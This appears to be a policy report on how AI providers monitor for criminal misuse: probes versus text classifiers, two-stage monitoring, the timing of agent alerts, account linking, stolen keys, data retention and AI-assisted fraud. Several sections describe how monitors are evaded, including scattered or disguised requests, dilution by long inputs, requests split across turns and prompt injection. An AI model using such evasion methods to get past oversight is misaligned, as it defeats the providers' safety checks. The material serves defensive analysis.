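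In Anthropic's first system, one classifier read the user's prompts and another read the model's answers. Attackers could exploit this by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing.

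### Probes

A model turns each token into long lists of numbers as it predicts the next word. A probe calculates a score from some of these numbers, so it reuses computation the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a small text classifier.

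Probes may also become more useful as models change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that depend on reading it may catch less. This is a bigger problem for detecting a model's own misconduct than for detecting misuse, because monitors can still read a criminal's requests and an agent's commands.

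The main drawback of probes is that they can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole input. When the researchers placed a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, the code diluted the average score, and the probe missed 99% of the attacks. They solved this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result.

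They compared this improved probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they gave written instructions and used as a text monitor.

| Error | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
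| Missed attacks that another model had disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run and wrongly flagged half as many of defenders' questions. But it missed about twice as many of the attacks that built up gradually or were disguised, which a provider should expect from a determined criminal. These probes check only requests, so a provider would need something else to check the answers.

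### Two-stage monitoring

Providers can combine the two methods by running a probe on every conversation and a text classifier only on those the probe flags. The classifier takes more compute, but it then delays only a small share of conversations. The probe can also use a low threshold for flagging, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic's second-generation system works this way. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores with almost equal weight, and would have refused 0.05% of requests, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe flagged. Combining the scores works well because they are less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers.

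| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the most convincing result. The evidence that adding a probe made the system harder to defeat is weaker because it rests on a small difference. Red-teamers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single exchange classifier. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system, but the version of that system in the table already refused only 0.073% of requests. The cheaper of the two all-text designs also refused fewer requests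 than the design with a probe.

All of these attacks were attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask for anything close to that, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws. A similar system for blocking hacking requests would probably refuse more honest customers.

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system on hacking requests. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. The system sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and did better than either monitor alone on an error measure that treated a false alert on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The margins of error were wide, so it is safer to conclude that the combination did about as well as Flash for much less money. Google has used the findings to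 deploy probes in Gemini.

Google's design treats a very high probe score as final, while Anthropic's always runs a second check before refusing. Anthropic's approach seems better for hacking, where an honest penetration tester may well produce a very high score.

### Reflection AI's cyber probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, is the most detailed public study of a probe for cyber misuse. It describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built for the company's Beam model and designed for long agent sessions.

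For each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one of Beam's layers and condenses them to 64. It uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers, from which it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1, so earlier parts of the session affect the current token's score. In one test session, a user asked the agent to permanently destroy billing records and described this as routine tidying up after a customer had left. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's command, while a text monitor that used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, flagged neither.

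The probe learned from labels on parts of a conversation. If developers label a whole session as harmful, the label also covers the greetings, the legitimate work and any refusal, so the probe can't learn which part was harmful. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A judge model then answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, given the preceding conversation. When the judge was unsure, it followed both possible answers, and the chunk got a label only if every path led to the same verdict.

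A probe trained on chunk labels was much better at picking out harmful requests than one trained on whole-session labels. It scored 0.90, compared with 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on whole-session labels was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm.

The training set had 52,387 conversations and just over a million labelled chunks, about 22% of them harmful. More than half the conversations came from deployment. An automated red-teaming agent produced another third by pursuing harmful and harmless goals in real or simulated computer systems, and two outside suppliers provided the rest. A probe trained only on the red-teaming agent's conversations did well on other conversations from that agent but scored 0.70 on conversations from the other sources. Training on a mixture of sources raised that score to 0.84. Providers should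 therefore be wary of a monitor trained only on conversations generated by red-teaming.

To compare monitors fairly, Alfano and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the benign sessions in a validation set, which they kept separate from the final test. They then measured performance on new sessions:

| | Cyber probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
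| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Benign sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was much better at locating harm within a session but barely better at finding harmful sessions. A harmful session usually contains several harmful chunks, and a monitor has to catch only one to flag the session. The probe would therefore help a lot if a provider wants to interrupt the harmful part and let the rest continue, but would add little accuracy if the provider only wants a list of suspicious sessions to review the next day.

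Even the twenty-point gap is somewhat uncertain, because models produced all the labels. The probe was trained on a million of the judge's verdicts and then evaluated against the same judge's labels, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy. Some of the probe's lead may come from having learned the judge's habits, including its mistakes. When the researchers read chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the judge had called benign, many appeared harmful. A few thousand chunks labelled by human security experts would give a better estimate of the true gap.

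The false positive rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose benign sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same setting. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03%, but it scored whole sessions at once rather than following them live. Text monitors also did better than the probe on single requests outside agent sessions when the researchers allowed few false positives. The case for the probe is therefore strongest for long sessions in which a provider wants to step in quickly.

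Live monitoring doesn't always allow the provider to step in quickly enough. The first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of 2,828 harmful test sessions, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The other 168 sessions set off no alert. In about a third of the sessions, then, the agent got past the first harmful chunk without setting off an alert. This may not matter if that chunk was a vague request, but it matters a great deal if it was a command that wiped a disk.

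Running the probe slowed the model only slightly. With 64 people using Beam at once on four graphics processors (GPUs), adding a fifth GPU for the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6%. But the fifth GPU is 25% more hardware, so output per GPU falls by about a fifth. Running the probe on one of the original four reduced output by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few users would notice the difference, and using an existing GPU is probably the better choice for most providers.

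### When most alerts are false

A provider also needs to know how many of its alerts are right. This is called precision:

- Precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Precision depends on how common misuse is, as well as on the monitor. If *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, then:

- Precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

When harmful sessions are rare, a monitor can catch most of them and still produce mostly false alarms. If a provider handles 10 million sessions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful sessions and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A monitor with 93.1% recall catches 931 of the harmful sessions. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 540 is correct.

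Suppose a second stage checks every alert and keeps 95% of the true ones and 0.5% of the false ones. This leaves about 884 true alerts and 2,500 false ones, so roughly one in four remaining alerts is true. If a human review takes ten minutes, about 70 full-time reviewers could check them all, compared with more than 10,000 without the second stage.

These rates are only for illustration. The 93.1% is Reflection AI's figure for chunks, the 5% is its validation limit for whole sessions that were hard to judge, and the second stage is invented. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

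| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 5% false positives | 931 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| One stage, 0.56% false positives, as in ordinary coding | 931 | 56,000 | 1.6% |
| Two stages, the second keeping 0.5% of false alerts | 884 | 2,500 | 26% |
| Two stages, the second keeping 5% of false alerts | 884 | 25,000 | 3.4% |

The last row shows what could happen if the two stages' errors are correlated. If the first monitor wrongly flags a harmless request, such as a penetration tester's, the second is more likely than average to flag it too. A second stage that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic may therefore keep far more than 0.5% of the first stage's false alerts. Providers should test the second stage on the cases that the first stage sends it. The second stage also can't catch any of the 69 harmful sessions that the first stage missed.

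A provider can also make the first stage stricter. At the stricter of its two settings, Reflection AI's probe flagged only 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions and caught 80.2% of harmful test sessions. In the invented example, that would produce about 800 true alerts and 9,000 false ones from a single monitor that takes little compute. But the 0.09% is based on only three flagged sessions, so the true number of false alerts could easily be twice as high.

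With precision this low, a provider shouldn't close accounts because of a single alert. Even in the better two-stage case, about three in four of these closures would be mistaken. Sending the conversation for another check, or steering the model towards a safer answer, does much less damage when the alert is false.

### Why long agent tasks are harder to judge

A monitor checking a single answer has to compare one question with one reply. An agent task may run to hundreds of messages, including web pages and files that other people wrote, and the harm may come from a combination of ordinary steps. Each step is also another chance for a false alert. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of harmless tasks with 100 steps. Reflection AI therefore set its thresholds by whole sessions.

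Timing is also difficult, and most earlier tests didn't measure it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of agents at work to test whether monitors raise the alarm at the right moment. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction arrives through prompt injection. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks and versions in which the agent refuses.

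Pramod and colleagues defined a "harm window" for each harmful task. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. The monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls inside the window. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late.

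The monitors did well on the divided tasks by the usual measure. When the researchers allowed at most 10% false positives, most flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful tasks. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first alert inside the window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the others came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

The monitors' results also depended on what the researchers asked them to judge. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks. It flagged 96% of the harmful divided tasks, but only 17% inside the window, and it did barely better than chance on prompt injections. Another read the same material but judged only the agent's current action. It flagged 94% of the divided tasks, 43% of them inside the window, and nearly all the prompt injections, 95% of them in time. A provider that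 can run only one text monitor for its agents should therefore have it judge the agent's current action.

The benchmark penalizes early alerts a little too heavily, since a provider would want to know that a user is working towards a crime before the agent does anything harmful. When the researchers also accepted alerts up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed alerts rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early alert is a good reason to monitor the rest of the session more closely, but not to block it, because an honest user's session may look the same at that point.

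Refusals also caused false alerts. In some records, the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step. When judging actions, most of the models that the researchers used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these records. A provider might want to log such attempts, but it gains nothing by interrupting an agent that has already refused. Reflection AI's chunk labels address this by training the probe to treat a refusal as harmless even when the request before it was harmful.

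These results are better for comparing monitors than for predicting how well one will work in live use. A single model from Google's open-weight Gemma family wrote all the agents' messages and the simulated results of their commands. For the divided tasks, models also decided where the windows opened, and when two of them labelled the same 40 tasks, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The windows were about ten messages long, so a small disagreement could turn a timely alert into an early one. The best timing scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the alert thresholds using the same data they used to calculate the scores.

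Even a monitor with perfect timing covers only one session, so it can miss someone who spreads the steps of a crime over several sessions or accounts.

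## Find and remove criminal accounts

To catch a criminal who splits a job across several sessions or accounts, a provider has to investigate the customer as well as the conversation, find the customer's other accounts, and remove all the accounts at once.

### From a first signal to a ban

Investigators start with content flagged by monitors, payment and network records, the timing of requests, and tips from outsiders. Payment records may show a stolen card, or one card paying for twenty accounts. Network records show where requests come from, and their timing may show that accounts with supposedly different owners always start and stop together. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, one of the networks described in its September 2026 report, after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group.

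Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. One shared feature proves little, because everyone at a university may use the same network address. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and a criminal's account shares some feature with one in 10,000 unrelated accounts. A search for that feature will return about 1,000 innocent customers. If the search also requires a second feature that is just as rare and independent of the first, it will usually return no innocent customers. Real features are seldom independent (customers of the same privacy service share several features), so a person should check the matches before anyone loses an account.

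Next, investigators read the flagged exchanges and the record of what any agents did to determine whether a crime is under way and who the victims are. They also decide when to ban accounts. If they ban the first account immediately, the criminal learns of the investigation and can switch to accounts the provider hasn't found. For this reason, when companies covertly copy its models, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before acting against it. Waiting makes sense when delay mainly harms the provider. But if an extortionist is inside a hospital's network, the provider should stop the account at once, even if it loses track of the criminal's other accounts.

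Banning an intruder's account doesn't remove their access to victims' networks. After losing Claude, the ShinyHunters affiliates could have kept using their stolen credentials by hand or with another company's model. Victims therefore need to be told quickly which systems the intruder reached and which credentials to replace, and an agent's log of commands often contains this information. Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts and also worked with victims, authorities and industry partners on the break-ins.

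The last step is to turn the findings into new detections. After the Central African case, Anthropic built automated checks for the operators' patterns of behaviour. Criminals can change a network address in minutes but find it harder to change how they work. But behavioural checks are more likely to flag innocent customers, so a provider should first run each new check on stored traffic to see whom it flags.

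### How the real user stays hidden

A company's software identifies itself to the provider with an access key, a string of characters it sends with every request. Anyone with a copy of the key can use the model on the company's account. Criminals find keys that developers left exposed in public code, phone apps and websites, and steal others during break-ins.

In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain. The lone hacktivist who breached at least 14 organisations worked for a month using only stolen keys and mixed the requests in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals can resell a stolen key or use it for free computing power, and anyone who traces the activity will find the key's owner first.

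Identity checks at sign-up could not have prevented this, because the companies that had signed up were genuine. The provider has to notice when an account's behavior changes, for example when an accountancy firm's software starts probing other companies' networks at night. It should then cancel the key but keep the account open, since the owner is also a victim. Customers can make stolen keys much less useful by replacing their keys often and restricting them to approved network addresses, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber.

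Resellers also use stolen keys, replacing each one as it runs out. Some also cheat their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but sent buyers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

When Anthropic detects signs of resale, it can ask account holders to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This stops resellers who use invented identities, but not those who have real people's documents. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies had also automated opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked victims into completing identity checks, which the criminal then exploited.

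The best evidence on mass-created accounts comes from cases of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is legitimate, but Anthropic found Chinese AI companies covertly distilling Claude through accounts that proxy services had opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. The averages below assume each company spread its requests evenly.

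| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A limit on each account's volume would not have affected Moonshot, because an account that makes six requests a day looks like any other light user's. Bans alone didn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Just Security describes earlier campaigns in which new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones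 to make the pattern harder to see.

Most extortionists couldn't afford to build a network like these, but they can rent access to one. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same accounts as Alibaba's, and the operators of a group of fake dating apps also relied on Chinese resellers. A provider therefore gains more by shutting down one of these services than by banning its accounts one at a time.

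### Keeping records

A provider needs records to link accounts, which is why Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rule's limits. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open material that automated systems have flagged, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Thirty days seems about right, because it covers all of the three-week case and nearly all of the hacktivist's month. A much longer period would mean storing far more innocent material to catch a few slower crimes.

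Business customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had negotiated. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Many customers told Anthropic that their own staff should do any human review of flagged material, because strict rules govern who may see documents such as privileged legal papers.

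Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced alternatives. Both can keep the provider's staff from reading the content, but they differ in who receives the alerts. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
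| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud partner | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives alerts | The provider's reviewers | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI learns the type and severity |
| Who can read flagged content | A small group of reviewers | The customer's own staff | The customer's own staff, unless they share it |

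These designs should work well against a thief using an honest customer's key, because the customer wants to know and can check its own logs. They work less well when the customer is the criminal, such as a front company set up to get access. Under Anthropic's design, the alert would go to the criminals themselves. OpenAI would still receive a signal and could close the account, but it would see only a category and a severity, so it would struggle to tell an extortionist from a penetration tester.

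Providers should therefore offer these arrangements only to organisations they know well. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits temporary zero retention to eligible organisations' own internal applications. Live classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

Privacy advocates worry more about governments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that police and private litigants will eventually seek whatever data a company stores. It wants AI companies to hold less data, insist on warrants and resist bulk orders, such as a demand to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. It also wants companies to tell users about a legal demand before complying, so that users can challenge it. Such a warning could alert a criminal, although US courts can order a company to delay the warning.

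The concern about bulk orders is strong, because the search tools a provider uses to find an extortionist's other accounts could also find everyone who asked about abortion pills. Neither company's new design helps here, since both are for business customers and people reveal the most in consumer chats. A provider can reduce the danger by linking accounts through payment and network records where possible, and searching chat content only once it has a specific suspect.

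### What to measure

The number of bans says little about how well enforcement works. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. A network like Moonshot's would add 5,380 to that total while stopping a single operator. A provider should count operators, and record three things about each:

- Time to detection: how long passed between the first harmful act and the first alert that led to action
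- Harm before the ban: how many organisations the operator broke into, whose data they took and, where known, how much money victims lost
- Return: whether the operator came back within, say, 90 days

A provider's average time to detection can hide its worst failures, so it should also publish its slowest cases. If it catches a hundred clumsy beginners within an hour but misses one stolen key for three weeks, the average will still be about six hours. Deleting records can also make detection look faster than it was. Investigators who have only 30 days of conversations may date a crime that began two months ago to the oldest exchange they can find.

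Returns by banned users are the hardest of the three to measure, because a provider can count only the ones it notices. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had a system for spotting banned users who came back. OpenAI still discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. That case involved violence, but an extortionist has more reason than most to hide a second account. A provider can estimate how many returns it misses by having staff pose as banned users and open new accounts, then counting how many its systems link to the banned ones.

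Faster bans also mean more mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appealed (10.6%), up from 1,700 out of 52,000 (3.3%) in the previous six months. The company may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, and the totals don't show which. Overturned bans were only about 0.4% of all bans, but that probably understates the error rate for real customers, because many banned accounts were presumably throwaways whose owners wouldn't bother to appeal.

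A wrongful ban can shut down a business that has built its product on the model. A provider can act quickly with less risk of this by first suspending one API key or blocking one kind of work, then asking the customer for an explanation. It should ban an account immediately only when it can see an attack happening.

### Publishing what investigators find

Anthropic's September report lists some of the criminals' network addresses and websites so that other companies can search their records for them. The criminals can read the list too. Publishing late reduces that risk but makes the list less useful. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped as far back as December 2025, and some of the addresses were probably out of use when it was published.

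Anthropic handled the dating-app case more carefully. It published details of infrastructure it believed the operators controlled, but privately told Apple and Google who had published the apps and how the apps had passed app-store review. This is a good model for other cases. Companies that can act on the details should get them privately and early, and everyone else can get them later. The provider should leave out whatever clue exposed the criminal, since it may need that clue again.

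### Sharing with other labs and with governments

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the main formal channel between labs. Member companies tell one another about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members take part, and the agreement is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyber threats. The Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and put legal protections in place.

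A small extortion case or an ordinary scam doesn't obviously fit that agreement. But the labs can use the channel more widely when they want to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now use the Forum to share information about distillation, which threatens their own business. They should also use it to share information about criminals who move between their models. For now, much of this sharing depends on individual investigators. In the dating-app case, Anthropic noticed that the operators were also using other companies' models and told those companies directly.

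Governments can see connections that no single provider can. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, three US agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were spreading their requests across direct access, cloud providers, other intermediaries and grey-market proxies. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the White House had said in April that it planned to share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies.

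American companies that share such information rely on a law from 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other. It also protects them from antitrust liability, which might otherwise make rivals wary of exchanging information. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

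Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that despite the uncertainty he hadn't seen much change in existing members' sharing, though new organisations may have held back. He thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation. The law was written for attacks on computer systems, so it probably gives little protection to a lab that wants to share details of a scam that involved no hacking.

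Police referrals raise different legal questions. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* explains that AI companies decide largely in private whether to report an alarming conversation, under emergency rules written for email. Those US rules let a provider voluntarily disclose the contents of messages when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, which is rare in data theft. Other exceptions cover cases such as protecting the provider's own service. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits over when AI companies have to report users (*The Star's AI complicates old Internet privacy risks (2026)*).

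For most cybercrime, police will need a legal order to get a suspect's conversations. A US agency can ask a company to preserve records for 90 days while the agency obtains the order, as Anthropic notes. But the agency has to know the records exist. If a victim reports a theft after five weeks and nothing in the account was flagged, the conversations may already be gone. A provider that has banned someone for a serious intrusion should therefore keep the records and tell the police that it has them, even when it can't yet hand over their contents.

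## Reduce fraud, where single messages look harmless

Hackers' requests to a model often reveal what they are doing, but fraudsters mostly need friendly, well-written messages, as do millions of honest customers. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this and ransomware for $32 million, although the FBI warns that the ransomware figure is artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business and repairs.

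### How much fraud involves AI

In 2025, the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, 71% of which came from investment scams.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
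| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as a government official | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

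The true share of fraud that involves AI is almost certainly higher than 4.3%, because victims can report only the AI they notice. Of 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation, 803 (0.4%) mentioned AI, but researchers at Columbia Engineering and their partners found that AI now writes more than half of spam emails. Spam and phishing aren't the same thing, but the gap is so wide that most victims probably don't know whether a person or AI wrote to them.

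Nobody knows what share of the losses AI caused. A romance scammer who uses a model to correct their grammar might have taken the same money without it. Some of the 22,364 complaints may also be about scams that used AI only as bait, such as a fake AI trading fund. As with hacking, there is no control group. The FBI has only one year of counts, so it can't show a trend yet, and its totals leave out victims who never report the fraud.

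### Phishing experiments

Researchers can make the missing comparison for small parts of a scam by sending different messages to different people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on its link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool had researched and written by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work.

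The tool looked up each recipient online, and 88% of its profiles were accurate and useful. Each email cost about four cents. The same work took the researchers about 34 minutes per recipient by hand. At those rates, 100,000 personalized emails would cost a criminal about $4,000 with AI, while doing the work by hand would take one person about 28 years of working time.

An earlier experiment with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), found that AI emails got clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while expert-designed emails got clicks from 69% to 79%. AI caught up in the later study partly because it improved and partly because the experts' email did worse. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails in the later study could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole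 group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. So AI matched a good expert's bulk email, but the later study doesn't show how it would compare with an expert who spent half an hour on every target.

In a much larger experiment with 7,700 people, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found that emails personalised by AI got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). This held whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the personal details made the difference rather than the quality of the prose. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Among 180 working adults in the US, the odds of intending to click rose 28% with each level of personalisation. These participants knew the emails were simulated, and they only reported whether they would click.

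Older people lose the most to fraud, but the evidence on how they respond to AI phishing is weaker. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked on at least one. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have clicked on an ordinary phishing email.

All these studies measured clicks or intentions, so they don't show how much money AI helps criminals take. They do suggest that providers should look for patterns of activity. A polite email about a research project is nearly impossible to classify by itself, but an agent that looks up thousands of private individuals and writes to each of them is easier to notice. Sales teams do this too, so this pattern justifies only a check on what the account is for.

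### AI in romance scams

Some scams depend on weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do much of the work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats.

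All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model, and the groups left the final stage, taking the money, to senior staff. The workers may not stay cheaper, since the price of running a given level of AI keeps falling.

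Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could win someone's trust over a week. Twenty-two volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. They thought both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. About ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the AI, and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

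The higher trust scores are better evidence than the app installations. The installations differed by only six people, which could be due to chance, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The two partners also recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, not the months of practice that real scammers get, so the AI may have outperformed only amateurs. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, while many real targets stop replying after a message or two. The study does establish that a 2025 model could pass as a caring friend for a week, which is most of the work the 87% do.

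### Thousands of AI personas on dating apps

By April 2026, a Chinese app studio was doing this on a large scale. Anthropic found that the studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, which averages at most about 94 per person, or fewer than seven a day. A user might expect about that many from one keen match. Each persona sent about 36 a day, which would be unremarkable for a character in a popular companion app.

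About three in four profiles in the apps were AI. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid by the task to do what Claude couldn't, such as joining a video call or following a user on social media. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins.

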